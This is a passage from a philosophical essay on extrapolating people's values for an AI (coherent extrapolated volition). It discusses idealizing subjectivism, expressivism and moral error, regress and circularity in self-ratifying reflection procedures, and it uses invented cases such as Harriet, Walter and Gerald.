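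This seems a good reason to correct people's beliefs, but it doesn't apply to Harriet's desire. She may understand what her co-worker's suffering would be like, and that may be what she enjoys about the prospect. Her desire would then survive an accurate forecast, and it would be for its object as it really is. In terms of the 2004 definition of CEV, Sobel has justified "if we knew more" but not "were more the people we wished we were".

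Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have failed to recognize that it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He thinks the core of subjectivism does require people's attitudes to be idealized, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. However these roles should be divided, supplying Harriet with facts and ridding her of a desire she dislikes are different enough to need separate defences.

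### When the person asks to be changed

On the own-standards reply, the second kind of change is defensible because Harriet wants it. Someone who practises the piano because she wants to play better need not be tracking an independent truth about how well she should play. If Harriet's own attitudes call for a change in her, they supply the reason that is missing according to premise 5.

Bernard Williams gave an answer of this type to justify idealizing people as informed. According to Sobel, Williams held that every rational deliberating agent already has a general interest in being factually informed, so informing them serves an interest of theirs. Sobel criticizes this justification in earlier work. One weakness is that it depends on people having that interest. A man might care little for the truth and, given the chance, alter himself so that he never again questioned a comforting falsehood.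 If people's own attitudes are the only reason for idealizing them, it is hard to see why he should be informed. A defender of the own-standards reply can accept that he need not be, but this kind of conclusion becomes hard to accept when someone's standards are settled but mistaken.

Rosati developed a fuller version in 1996, which she called two-tier internalism. On Sobel's description, the desires that count are those people would have under conditions that they themselves find authoritative, at least when they are sober and aware. This view is very close to the own-standards reply, although "sober and aware" already improves the person a little. Sobel would resist the proposal, but he thinks it does better than Enoch's favoured form of subjectivism at ensuring that people are not alienated from what is supposed to be good for them.

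Enoch's challenge returns here in a different form. He says Robert Noggle's view, which gives priority to the desires a person identifies with more strongly, faces an exactly analogous demand to explain why some desires count and not others, even though it doesn't idealize, since the desires are actual ones. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his later reply to Sobel, again starts from the fact that these theories rarely count all of our actual responses and instead privilege some. Harriet's wish to be changed explains why she has a reason to be changed. But she also has a reason not to be, since she wants her co-worker to suffer and will be less likely to bring that about once she stops wanting it.

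Enoch takes the default subjectivist view to give authority to everything a person actually wants, including desires the person disowns. Sobel replies that this default was supposed to be attractive because it would never present people with a "good" that is alien to them. But people are already alienated from some of their actual desires, as Harriet is from her malice. A theory that serves her malice gives her the kind of result that sticking to actual desires was meant to prevent.

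Alienation is a better reason to discount the malice than to favour standards in general, because people can be alienated from their standards too. A man who grew up in a severe household may still judge himself by its rules, yet experience them as his father's rather than his own. His alienation is a reason to give less weight to the standard and more to the desires it condemns.

Combining Sobel's point with Watson's strengthens the case for Harriet's scruple. An extrapolator has to decide which changed version of Harriet would still speak for her, and her scruple includes a relevant judgment, that she would be better without the malice. Her malice involves no view about what she should be like. It gives her a reason to stay malicious only as a means of hurting her co-worker, much as wanting to win a quarrel gives someone a reason to stay angry. If she also thought that a person ought to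 hate her enemies, that would be a rival standard, and the extrapolator would have to weigh the two on equal terms.

Standards outrank other wishes only on the question of how the person should change, because that is the question they address. This doesn't imply that a woman who loves dancing should stay at home tonight. But an AI deciding whether to extrapolate her into someone who never dances should ask whether she would regard that as an improvement, and her love of dancing will probably affect her answer. Defining standards as the attitudes that judge changes doesn't guarantee that a person's standards agree with one another, even if, as an objector could say, it does guarantee that they outrank other wishes.

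### Conflict among standards

Frankfurt's account assumes that the person has made up her mind. Greenspan, discussing his view, describes a woman who smokes because she has an immediate desire to, and notes that the description assumes she has committed herself at the upper level and isn't torn about how much her health matters to her. Frankfurt's later essays treat wholeheartedness as the resolution of this kind of conflict, but many people have not resolved it. A man may want to become more forgiving and also want to become someone who holds others to account. A change that made him quicker to forgive would meet one of his standards and violate the other, so by the definition in the previous section he neither approves nor rejects it.

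It is tempting to bring in coherence as a referee. A woman prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays a little each time to exchange a ticket for one she prefers, she can go all the way round the circle and end up with the ticket she started with and less money. She has a good reason, by her own lights, to want coherent preferences. But she can get them by reversing any one of the three:

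| Preference she reverses | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

All three orders are equally coherent, and each puts a different city first. She has to change something to be coherent, but coherence doesn't determine what.

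Requiring coherence may also be too demanding. Someone devoted both to her parents and to a political cause will find that the two sometimes clash. An extrapolation that strictly required coherence might discard one of these commitments, when she would prefer to keep both and muddle through. She may value coherence as one good thing among several. If so, an AI that let it eliminate her other values would be giving it a priority that she does not.

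Some defenders of idealization hope that people's standards are more orderly than they appear. On this view, a person is already committed to some procedure for working out what to value, even if they can't describe it. They are unsure what they would value in the way someone can be unsure what a fixed program will output after a long calculation, and an extrapolation only has to run the program.

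Bob, another character from the same debate, tests this hope. Suppose that Bob wants to settle his values by means of a moral parliament, a procedure in which representatives of the moral views he takes seriously argue, bargain and vote. He has to decide how to set it up, including how many seats each view gets and what the voting rules are. But his choice depends on the weather, on what he ate for breakfast, and on the order in which he has read certain books. We can write p(w) for the parliament that Bob would set up in circumstances w. If Bob had a determinate plan, p(w) would stay the same when w varied in ways irrelevant to the plan. Since p(w) changes with things as irrelevant as the weather, he has no determinate plan.

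Tired people make mistakes in addition, but the sum still has an answer, and we can use arithmetic to find which results are wrong. If the changes in Bob's parliament are also noise, we have only Bob to help us find the errors. He would presumably say that breakfast shouldn't affect how his values are weighed. That standard rules out breakfast as a reason for choosing one parliament over another, but it doesn't identify the undistorted parliament, because Bob had eaten something in both cases, whether porridge or toast, and he would be no more neutral hungry. The effect of reading order is even harder to dismiss as noise, because Bob would count being changed by books as a large part of learning.

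We could ask Bob which circumstances best represent how he wants to decide. If he always gave the same answer, we could use the parliament he would choose in those circumstances. But his answer may also vary with the weather and the books. By Frankfurt's 1987 test, Bob has not decisively committed to any of these parliaments, because he has good reason to expect that he would choose differently if he reconsidered. We could improve Bob before asking him, but we would need a procedure for improving him, and this starts the regress that arises when standards are themselves idealized.

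A person's values can be made to fit together in different ways, and the differences could matter a great deal. A committed environmentalist might also want friends, an interesting life and meaningful work. One way of reconciling these values produces a conservationist, and another produces a saboteur who blows up power stations and finds friendship and purpose among other saboteurs. Each would be appalled by the other, partly because they started from the same concerns. If her present standards don't determine which she should become, an AI that picks one can't claim to be following them.

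Bob is invented, so his case can't show how many people are like him. Even Bob is probably not indeterminate about everything. All his possible parliaments might reject a voting rule under which every faction loses badly, and few of them would probably tell him to spend his life eating bricks. If he would approve a change whatever the weather and whatever he had read, an AI could act on that approval. Similarly, Harriet might be as changeable as Bob about moral parliaments and still want to be rid of her malice every day of the year. Her standards would then settle what should happen to the malice, while leaving much else about her open.

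Where Bob's answers do vary, he may have to make a choice that nothing about him has yet determined. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Frankfurt came to understand identification in terms of decisions. If that is right, Bob's choice of a parliament would partly create the standard that he goes on to use. An AI could predict which parliament he would choose in particular weather and after a particular breakfast, but if it adopted that parliament on his behalf, it would be responsible for having picked those conditions. Averaging over all the possible Bobs, or drawing one by lot, would avoid favouring any one set of conditions, but Bob's approval of these procedures may also depend on the weather.

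## Mistakes that a person's own standards cannot reveal

Suppose that Clara, unlike Bob, gives the same answers every day, whatever she had for breakfast. She knows what sort of person she wants to become, and her standards of improvement agree with one another. An AI could extrapolate her by those standards without choosing between rival versions of them. But if it uses her standards exactly as they are, it has no way to count any of them as mistaken.

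Clara's standards, S₀, would be mistaken if they led her to reject a change that would be an improvement for her, or to approve one that wouldn't be. The own-standards reply rules out both, because it defines an improvement for her as a change she approves by S₀. She uses S₀ to judge everything else about herself, but neither she nor the AI has anything with which to judge S₀. Her standards are like the watch in Enoch's example, which could not be wrong because its reading would determine the time.

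Clara can still make other mistakes, such as misdescribing her standards or thinking that a motive meets them when it doesn't, as Fred did when he mistook his hatred of Steve for public spirit. An AI could correct these errors and remain faithful to S₀. But people were to be extrapolated because they can be wrong about what to value, as well as about their motives. If whatever Clara wanted were good for her just because she wanted it, she could never be mistaken about her own good. Extrapolating her by her own standards allows her wants to be mistaken but still treats her standards as infallible.

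People don't usually treat their standards this way. Suppose Clara thinks she should settle conflicts among her moral views in favour of the simplest principle, and then learns that this would end her special concern for her own children. She might accept the result, but she might also wonder whether simplicity deserves so much weight. She can know exactly what the procedure would lead her to think and still suspect that it is a bad procedure.

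Stepwise approval lets a person's standards change, so it removes any flaw that she would want to remove at some stage. But a flaw remains if she would not want to remove it at any stage she could reach through changes she approves.

### A man who would rather not know

Suppose a man named Walter takes comfort in believing that his father was a hero of the wartime resistance, when in fact his father informed on the neighbours. Walter admires loyalty and a settled mind, and he thinks a good son improves by doubting less. If an AI let him choose how it extrapolated him, he would have it remove his capacity to doubt his father before letting him read and reflect. He would end up calm and consistent, but he would never learn the truth about his father.

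Suppose the AI shows the modelled Walter the archives anyway. "If we knew more" is the first condition in the definition of CEV, and nearly every idealizing theory includes something like it. But this is a change for the worse by S₀. After seeing the archives, the modelled Walter may despise his father and distrust loyalty altogether. If the real Walter asks why this stranger should speak for him, the AI can't answer that it chose the differences by his own standards, which is the only answer the own-standards reply provides.

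Suppose instead that the AI keeps the archives shut. It then acts for a version of Walter who is wrong about his father and can no longer find out. If he wants the town square named after his father, the AI will help rename it, even though it knows what his father did. This is like handing Fred box A while knowing that the diamond is in box B, except that Fred would complain when he opened the box, while Walter has arranged never to discover the mistake.

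One could reply that Walter's own values call for the truth. In a simpler case from the debate about idealizing subjectivism, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that aliens built it and that it feels nothing. An AI that knows this can see that taking the puppy to the park won't get Alfred what he wants. Similarly, if Walter wants to honour a brave man, renaming the square won't do it, and the AI can work this out without teaching the modelled Walter anything.

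But this corrects only his choice of means. To find out what Walter would think of loyalty, or of the neighbours' families, if he knew the facts, the AI has to model a Walter who has learned them. Some of his values may give him a reason to learn them, but by his standards he should not. If standards outrank other wishes on the question of how a person should change, the idealized Walter never reads the archives.

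Requiring a person to judge an accurate description of each change doesn't help either. Walter's favourite first step would stop him from discovering that his father was an informer. He can't consider an accurate description of that step without learning what he doesn't want to know. If the AI insists on giving him one, it violates his standards by informing him before the extrapolation begins. If it offers something vaguer, such as "you will stop doubting your father", he will approve the step, and his false belief about his father will become permanent.

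Standards can be too permissive as well. Someone who prides himself on being willing to look at anything might agree to watch Arbital's brain-hacking spiral. To protect him, the AI would have to keep it from him, which would again go against his own standards.

### What it is to doubt a moral opinion

Walter is wrong about an ordinary fact, which anyone with access to the archives could check. When a person's standards protect an opinion about what matters, it is harder to say what it would mean for that opinion to be mistaken. Philosophers have examined this version of the problem most precisely in a debate about expressivism, the view that moral judgments express desire-like attitudes, such as disapproval of stealing, rather than describe moral facts.

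Expressivists have trouble explaining the ordinary remark "I think stealing is wrong, but I might be mistaken". Someone who thinks that grass is green can worry that her belief misrepresents the grass. If her judgment about stealing is a form of disapproval, it is not obvious what she could worry about. Simon Blackburn, who coined the term "quasi-realism" for the project of showing that expressivists are entitled to such remarks, proposed an answer in *Ruling Passions* (1998).

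*Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) quotes a passage in which Blackburn lists the qualities he admires in a person who forms moral opinions: information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. Other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to suppose that he never does. So when he worries that one of his own opinions is mistaken, he is worrying that he would give it up if he improved in these respects. On this picture, a true moral opinion is one that would survive every improvement. Blackburn means this to explain what people are thinking when they doubt themselves, not to define moral truth.

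Bex-Priestley imagines a hall of observers, where those further north are better informed and those further east are more sensitive. He stands near the south-west corner, and Irene, the observer he most admires, stands far to the north-east. When he doubts his opinion that it was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003, he is allowing that Irene might not share it. If Irene thinks she ought to be standing somewhere else, he should trust her and consult the observer who stands there.

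Like Blackburn's account, own-standards extrapolation starts from a person's present idea of improvement and gives authority to the person they would become by improving in that way. So if Blackburn's account makes some mistakes impossible, we should expect own-standards extrapolation to do so too.

### Egan's argument

Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that Blackburn's account makes some mistakes impossible, but only for the person using it. His argument depends on the notion of a stable belief, one that its holder would not give up through any change they would endorse as an improvement. He calls an error fundamental if the mistaken belief is stable.

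When the changes come in a series, the definition leaves open which standards the believer uses to judge them. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, considers the believer's present standards, those she would have at the end of the series, and those she would have at the time of each change. He favours the last of these, which amounts to stepwise approval. If a belief is stable in this sense, its holder has no rational way to abandon it. This wouldn't follow if she used only her present standards, because improvements she accepts today might lead her to accept others that she would now refuse.

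Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, notes that a person's opinion is stable only if it is impossible for her to change it by improving. It is not enough that she will never in fact change it, or that she could keep it through an endless series of improvements. In the notation used here, a judgment that a person makes at P₀ is stable if she still makes it at every Pₙ that she could reach by a path with stepwise approval.

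To see how the argument works, take Ruth, who accepts Blackburn's account:

1. A moral belief is stable if no change that its holder would count as an improvement would lead them to give it up.
2. Other people can hold stable moral beliefs that are false.
3. On Blackburn's account, a moral belief of Ruth's is false only if some improvement would lead her to give it up.
4. So Ruth's stable moral beliefs cannot be false.
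5. So Ruth has a guarantee, before she looks at any evidence about herself, against a kind of error that other people can make.
6. But nobody has a guarantee of this kind that others lack.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. The usual support for premise 2 is Allan Gibbard's 1999 example of an imaginary Caligula who aims solely to make others suffer as much as possible. His attitudes are perfectly coherent, and no series of changes that he would endorse at the time would stop him thinking that he should torture people. Ruth can still say that he is wrong, because she judges his errors by her own idea of improvement, but she judges her own errors by the same idea and so can't find a stable error among them.

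Ridge adds that anyone else who accepts quasi-realism can reason as Ruth does and claim the same special guarantee. It is doubtful that a view that entitles everyone to this conclusion is coherent.

### Whether the guarantee can be avoided

Blackburn replied in 2009 that premise 3 conflates changes that Ruth would regard as improvements with changes that really are improvements. He accepts that an opinion is true if no real improvement would undermine it. Egan's argument needs the stronger claim that an opinion is true if nothing Ruth could recognize as an improvement would undermine it, and Blackburn denies this. If he is right, Ruth can hold a stable opinion and still be wrong, because an improvement that she would never recognize as one would change her mind.

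Ridge concedes that Egan slips between these kinds of change and that this undermines Egan's argument as stated. But Ridge doesn't think the reply fully meets the challenge. An expressivist who wants to talk about improvements that Ruth can't recognize still has to explain what she would be thinking if she believed there were some.

According to Bex-Priestley, Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn had not described any coherent state of mind that the words "I might be stably mistaken" could express. For an expressivist, to judge that a change is an improvement is to approve of it. So if Ruth thinks some improvement would undermine her stable opinion, she approves of a change while believing she would approve of no change with that result. She can't consistently think this about herself, although she can about Caligula.

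Ridge himself answers that Ruth may expect an opinion to survive every improvement without being certain that it will. Someone can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow and still admit a small chance that it won't. Similarly, Ruth can say that her opinion is stable but might be mistaken, because it might not be stable after all. Ridge grants that if she were completely certain that it was stable, she would have to think it immune to error. But he thinks that anyone that certain is already smug, whether or not she is an expressivist.

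This gives Ruth some humility, but it doesn't let her think that her opinion might be both stable and false. Gamester compares this to a pen that someone is about to drop. We can believe that it will fall and allow that it might not, but we can't make sense of it both falling and not falling. Bex-Priestley reaches the same conclusion by arguing that, even if Ruth isn't certain that any of her opinions is stable, she has to accept that any stable opinion of hers is true. A realist, who thinks that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, wouldn't accept this about his own opinions.

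Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons took a different approach in 2015. As Gamester reports their view, people are often thought reasonable in sticking to their own judgment when they disagree with someone equally well placed, so Ruth need not be unpardonably smug if she favors her own. But a person can be entitled to keep an opinion and still be wrong about it. After arguing with an intelligent friend, Ruth may go on believing that it is wrong to eat meat, but she ought to be able to think that the friend might be right.

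Gamester also thinks that an expressivist can make some sense of this possibility by supposing that expressivism itself is false. If moral facts exist independently of us, her stable opinions might not match them. So she can be modest about her theory of ethics even if the theory doesn't let her be modest about her stable opinions.

Bex-Priestley concludes that expressivists should accept the guarantee. Someone who accepts it can still doubt any particular opinion they hold, since perhaps none of them is stable, and can believe that many people are better at moral inquiry. But they can't believe that they have mistakes they could never correct by changes they would welcome. They have to check everyone else for this defect, including their own past and future selves. This matters for extrapolation because a later self produced by brainwashing could be as badly mistaken as Caligula.

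Gamester tries to remove most of the asymmetry. If Ruth regards another person's outlook as no worse than hers, she has no good reason to claim a protection that the other person lacks. If the two of them would disagree however much each improved, he suggests that neither is determinately right. But if Ruth has reasons to think an outlook is worse than hers, such as its being less informed or less coherent, she can say that its holder is vulnerable to errors that she is not. She is then relying on those reasons, not just on her outlook being her own. This seems a fair account of how careful people ought to think about each other, although it still depends on which outlooks Ruth considers worse.

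### The contented bigot

Gerald lives in a river town and thinks that the people on the far bank matter less than his own. He is well informed about them and happy to learn more. He knows that they feel pain as he does and love their children as much. But he considers sympathy for them a weakness, and he would refuse any change that made him feel more of it. Unlike Harriet, he doesn't want to lose his attitude. Suppose his bigotry would survive any series of changes, each of which he would approve at the time, whether he learned, reflected or removed inconsistencies. Then it is stable in Egan's sense.

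So if an AI extrapolates Gerald by his own standards, his bigotry stays. It would stay even if the AI gave him all the information that Walter refused, because he doesn't think any of it counts against him. Gamester's proposal wouldn't change his views either, since he thinks his neighbours' sympathetic outlooks are worse than his own.

Blackburn can say that sympathy would be a real improvement that Gerald will never recognize as one. A defender of the own-standards reply can't say this when deciding how to extrapolate Gerald, because on that reply his own standards determine which changes are improvements. The defender is therefore committed to something very like the claim that Blackburn disowned. The reply does avoid the smugness, because an AI that extrapolates everyone this way gives everyone, including Caligula, the same guarantee. Bex-Priestley describes a similar response for expressivists,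 which is to relativize truth and say that settled eccentrics are only different, not mistaken.

Perhaps few real bigots are like Gerald. Gamester suspects that people who defend eating meat could always change their minds if they made up for some lack of information, sensitivity or coherence. Many bigots probably also believe false things about the people they despise, or hold a standard of fairness that they fail to apply. Their own standards could then help correct them. But we can't assume that everyone is like this, and it would be odd to define a faithful extrapolation in a way that works only if they are.

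A subjectivist can accept much of this. She can say that the bigotry really is part of Gerald's volition, and that an AI that removed it would be replacing him with somebody more agreeable. She can add that the own-standards reply was meant to ensure faithfulness to people, which doesn't guarantee decency. She can also condemn Gerald by her own standards, try to stop him, and want an AI that combines many people's volitions to give weight to those of his neighbours. But if Gerald's own standards settle what is valuable for him, she can't say that he is wrong about that.

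A realist will say that Gerald is mistaken. If the people on the far bank matter as much as anyone else, he is wrong about them, and he stays wrong however much he improves by his own standards. An AI that extrapolates him by those standards only makes his mistaken view more consistent and better informed.

The realist must also explain how he knows that Gerald's moral faculties are faulty and his own are not. Bex-Priestley asks the same question about Caligula and thinks expressivists can answer it more easily, because they can't coherently believe that they are the hopeless ones. But Gerald can give the same answer if he is an expressivist. Although it may reassure him, it gives an AI no reason to trust his standards over his neighbours'.

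Many people who doubt that there are independent moral facts still want to call Gerald's standards mistaken. They can't appeal to moral facts, and his present standards don't condemn him, so they naturally say that he wouldn't have these standards if he had spent a year on the other side of the river. Similarly, Walter wouldn't want to close off inquiry if he understood what he was shutting out, and the man who will look at anything would avoid the spiral if he knew what it does. All three claims appeal to standards the person would have after some improvement, so the AI would have to idealize the standards before using them to extrapolate the person.

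## Idealizing the standards themselves: the regress and the circle

Gerald's critics say he wouldn't have his present standards if he had spent a year on the other side of the river. Gerald can ask why that year should count. If he had spent it with the people in his own town who most despise the far bank, he would have become more contemptuous. Either year would change his standards, and he would probably be glad afterwards that he had spent it that way. His critics need a reason to call the first year an improvement and the second a corruption. They can't get one from his present standards, which count sympathy for the far bank as a weakness.

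They could say that a wiser Gerald would choose the year across the river. But an AI would then have to know which changes make Gerald wiser, and he and his critics would disagree about those too.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the difficulty becomes an argument that nobody has a right idealization procedure at all:

1. An idealization procedure is right for a person only if that person's standards of improvement select it.
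2. A person's present standards may be mistaken, so only improved standards can do the selecting.
3. Standards improve only by going through some idealization procedure.
4. If that procedure is not itself right for the person, the new standards have no authority to select anything.
5. No procedure owes its rightness to itself, whether directly or by way of other procedures.
6. So every right procedure owes its rightness to another right procedure, and that one to another, without end.
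7. If every procedure in an endless series owes its rightness to the next, none of them is right.
8. So no procedure is right for anyone.

Premise 1 is the own-standards reply, and premise 2 comes from cases like Walter's and Gerald's. Without premise 4, an AI could drug Gerald into admiring any procedure and then cite his admiration as its authority for using that procedure.

According to Premise 2, present standards can't do the selecting because they may be mistaken. Fallibility alone doesn't disqualify a judge, since a doctor who is sometimes wrong may still be the best person to choose a treatment. But the doctor's choice doesn't make the treatment work, whereas Gerald's present standards, if they do the selecting, make a procedure right for him by selecting it. If they can be mistaken about which procedure is right, something else must make it right.

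Let Q₁ be the year across the river. Q₁ is right for Gerald if he would choose it after Q₂, which might be a long course of history and philosophy. Q₂ is right only if he would choose it after Q₃, and so on. Frankfurt's series of higher-order desires also had no natural end, but Harriet could have had all those desires without otherwise changing. In Gerald's series, each new step changes him further, and any of these changes could go wrong.

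One can avoid the conclusion by rejecting premise 2 and using a person's unimproved judgments to select a procedure, or by rejecting premise 5 and letting standards support one another. Premise 7 is also open to question, since some endless series are harmless.

### The best voting rule

The most direct way to reject premise 5 is to say that the right procedure is the one a person would choose after going through that very procedure. This replaces the endless series with a circle. A group of people who disagree about how to vote shows the difference. They can't settle this by voting under the best rule, because they disagree about which rule is best. If they look for a rule for choosing the voting rule, they will need another rule for choosing that one, and so on, and they will never get to vote. If they instead define the best voting rule as the one that would win a vote held under the best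 voting rule, their definition is circular.

Suppose a club has nine members. Five want to decide everything by simple majority, and four want any change in the rules to need two thirds of the votes. If the club votes by simple majority, simple majority wins by five to four. If the two-thirds rule is already in force, a motion to replace it gets only five of the six votes it needs and fails. Each rule survives a vote held under it, so whichever one we start by calling the best will fit the circular definition.

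The regress leaves the club without a result, while the circle gives it one, but a different starting rule would have given the opposite result with just as much support.

### Vicious and harmless series

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to the next. Lacking a last member isn't a fault in itself. Every natural number has a successor, and few people find this worrying. A series in which every event is caused by an earlier one has the same structure, but is harder to accept because there is good evidence that time began a finite time ago. The objection is that there would be too many events. There may well be infinitely many possible ways of changing Gerald, so the fault in the series of procedures is a different one.

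The direction of dependence matters more. A stone can be the only member of a set, that set can be the only member of another set, and so on forever. Each set depends on the thing before it, but the stone depends on none of the sets, so the series is harmless. Harriet might similarly approve of her opposition to her malice, approve of that approval, and so on. This endless series would also be harmless as long as everything rested on her original opposition. The series of procedures is different because Q₁ depends on Q₂, which depends on Q₃, and so on.

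The encyclopedia compares a series of this second kind to borrowing sugar. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends somewhere, the last lender is a bag short, and we know where Anne's sugar came from. If it never ends, Anne has gained a bag and nobody has lost one. Similarly, if each procedure borrows its authority from the next without end, that authority seems to come from nowhere.

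Some philosophers are less troubled by this. Ricki Bliss, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, discusses series in which each thing depends for its existence on the next. She argues that each member's existence is explained by the next member, but that the series doesn't explain why anything in it exists at all. On her view, such a series is harmless if we only wanted an explanation for each member, but vicious if we wanted the general one.

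If Bliss's view carries over to procedures, premise 7 is too strong, but this doesn't help the own-standards reply much. To answer the replacement charge, a defender of the reply must explain why any changed person should speak for the original. It isn't enough to say that one changed person has the support of a second, who has the support of a third. Also, if one endless series Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on supports Gerald's year across the river, another endless series R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on could support his year among the bigots. In each series, Gerald would choose every procedure after going through the next. So if endless support could make a procedure right, it could make both years right for him, and an AI would still have no reason to prefer either.

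### Reflecting on how to reflect

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what can happen when people repeatedly apply their standards to those same standards.

Clara, who wondered whether simplicity deserved so much weight, now asks how much weight consistency deserves. Sometimes a principle she accepts clashes with her intuition about a particular case. Let w, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight she gives to consistency over intuition. At 0 she always keeps the intuition, and at 1 she always keeps the principle. She can reflect on whether w is too high or too low, but she has to use some weight while she does so. Let f(w) be the weight she would favour after reflecting with weight w. A weight is self-approving if f(w) = w, meaning that Clara would keep it after using it to reflect.

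Everything now depends on f, and the table follows three possible Claras through four rounds of reflection, rounded to two decimal places.

| How she reflects | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(w) = 0.5w + 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | approaches 0.4 |
| f(w) = 0.5w + 0.2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.44 | approaches 0.4 |
| f(w) = 3w² − 2w³ | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.26 | approaches 0 |
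| f(w) = 3w² − 2w³ | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.74 | approaches 1 |
| f(w) = 1 − w | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | alternates for ever |

With f(w) = 0.5w + 0.2, each round halves the distance between Clara's weight and 0.4, because f(w) − 0.4 = 0.5(w − 0.4). Whether she starts with complete faith in principles or none, repeated reflection brings her as close to 0.4 as we like, and 0.4 is the only self-approving weight. If everyone reflected like this, it would matter much less that their present standards might be mistaken.

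With f(w) = 3w² − 2w³, reflection exaggerates whichever way Clara already leans. If she starts at 0.45, she trusts her intuitions a little more than her principles, finds that her intuitions handle many cases well, and comes to trust them more, until she relies on them almost entirely. If she starts at 0.55, she ends up relying almost entirely on her principles instead. The weights 0, 0.5 and 1 are self-approving, but she stays at 0.5 only if she starts exactly there, and the slightest change sends her towards 0 or 1.

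Yudkowsky thought something similar might happen with definitions of volition. Different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", or all lead to much the same one. He suggests that an AI could survey the starting points and endpoints to see whether one obviously stands out, perhaps by extrapolating what humane philosophers would think of them. If several endpoints remained, each best by its own criterion, he would accept that, provided people ended up with a nice place to live. This may be reasonable for a programmer who has done the best they can. But the survey needs a way to extrapolate the philosophers, and it is hard to tell Clara that her standards determine an endpoint when a slightly different mood would have led her to the opposite one.

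With f(w) = 1 − w, Clara overcorrects. After reflecting with a weight of 0.2, she is dismayed by how inconsistent her views are and favours 0.8. After reflecting with 0.8, she misses the intuitions she had to give up and favours 0.2 again. Only 0.5 is self-approving, and she never reaches it from any other weight. Yudkowsky calls a similar condition "muddle", in which someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. He thinks a young AI that finds too much muddle should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess what people want.

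### Why self-approval is cheap

The circular definition requires only that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that it gets approval after the fact. Maria's novel already passed this test, and the second Clara's case weakens the hope that the novel was an exception and that bad procedures would usually fail. Her reflections could end at either extreme, and they would pass the test either way.

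In the model, some weight passes the test whenever f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the weight Clara uses make only small changes in the weight she favours. She can't favour a weight below 0 or above 1, so f(w) − w is zero or more when w is 0 and zero or less when w is 1. Since f(w) − w changes without jumps, it must be zero for some w from 0 to 1, and that weight is self-approving. A self-approving weight therefore exists whether Clara reflects well or badly. If she were so complacent that she always favoured the weight she had just used, every weight would pass.

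Brainwashing can pass too. In an example from the debate about idealizing subjectivism, someone brainwashes a person into caring only about making paperclips and regarding the process as enlightenment. The brainwasher may hardly need to instill that second attitude. The victim now wants to make paperclips, and if the process counts as idealization, that is what she ought to do, so she is likely to be happy to count it as one. Her approval shows that her new values fit the process that gave them to her, but it is almost no evidence of what she cared about before.

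So if the right procedure is whichever one ratifies itself, a great many procedures will be right and will lead to very different values. The circular definition again allows the improper changes that premise 4 was meant to exclude, just as after-the-fact approval allowed the pill that makes murder seem right.

We could ask for more than self-approval and require that people reach the same endpoint wherever they start. The first Clara satisfies this requirement, since every start leads to 0.4. But suppose a course of indoctrination gives everyone complete faith in principles, so that f(w) = 1 whatever w is. Every start then leads to exactly 1 in a single round, whereas the first Clara only gradually approaches 0.4. If her 0.4 seems to have more authority, it is because we imagine her reaching it by thinking the matter over, and we already regard thinking as a better way to change one's mind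 than indoctrination. Many people would agree, but that judgment has to come from outside the model.

The model also assumes a particular way of reflecting. Suppose that f describes what happens when Clara thinks alone, and that when she argues with friends the rule is g(w) = 0.5w + 0.35, which leads to 0.7 from any starting weight. Each way of reflecting converges to a single self-approving weight. To choose between 0.4 and 0.7, she has to choose whether to think alone or with her friends, and her choice might depend on which she had been doing lately.

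### Rightness, knowledge and computation

The regress argument is about what makes a procedure right. It is easy to confuse this with the question of how anyone could know that the procedure is right, or whether a computer could finish running it.

Clara's case shows that these questions can have different answers. If f(w) = 0.5w + 0.2 and she starts at 1, a computer that simulates her reflections one by one will never reach 0.4 exactly, but we can find where she is heading by solving w = 0.5w + 0.2. So an endless process can have a definite result that is easy to calculate. With f(w) = 1 − w, we can work out what she will think after any number of rounds, but we still haven't found anything that makes 0.2 or 0.8 the right weight for her. A process can also have a definite result that nobody can discover, just as a sufficiently remote digit of π has a definite value that nobody will ever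 calculate.

The infinite recursion that worries Yudkowsky is a problem of computation. The AI is supposed to check whether anything people do now threatens parts of the future that they will value. But the AI's own actions are one of the main influences on that future, so it would have to predict its output before producing it. A programmer might solve this by having the AI evaluate things in a suitable order, but would still have to explain why the standards it consults have any authority.

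Programmers may still be able to build something despite the regress argument. Yudkowsky wanted only a starting definition good enough to improve on, because "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." But if Clara objects to the programmers' definition, they can't defend it by saying that a volition extrapolated using that definition would approve of it.

The difference between rightness and computation also appears in a debate about moral uncertainty. A woman who is unsure whether utilitarianism or Kant's ethics is correct may want a rule for acting under that uncertainty, such as following the theory she finds most probable. If she is unsure about this rule as well, she seems to need another rule for that uncertainty, and so on. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney states the problem for "unbounded agents", who can effortlessly do any reasoning that a human could do with unlimited time, pencils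 and paper. They know all the truths of logic but can still be unsure which basic norms are true, so faster computers wouldn't remove the regress.

### A series of checkers

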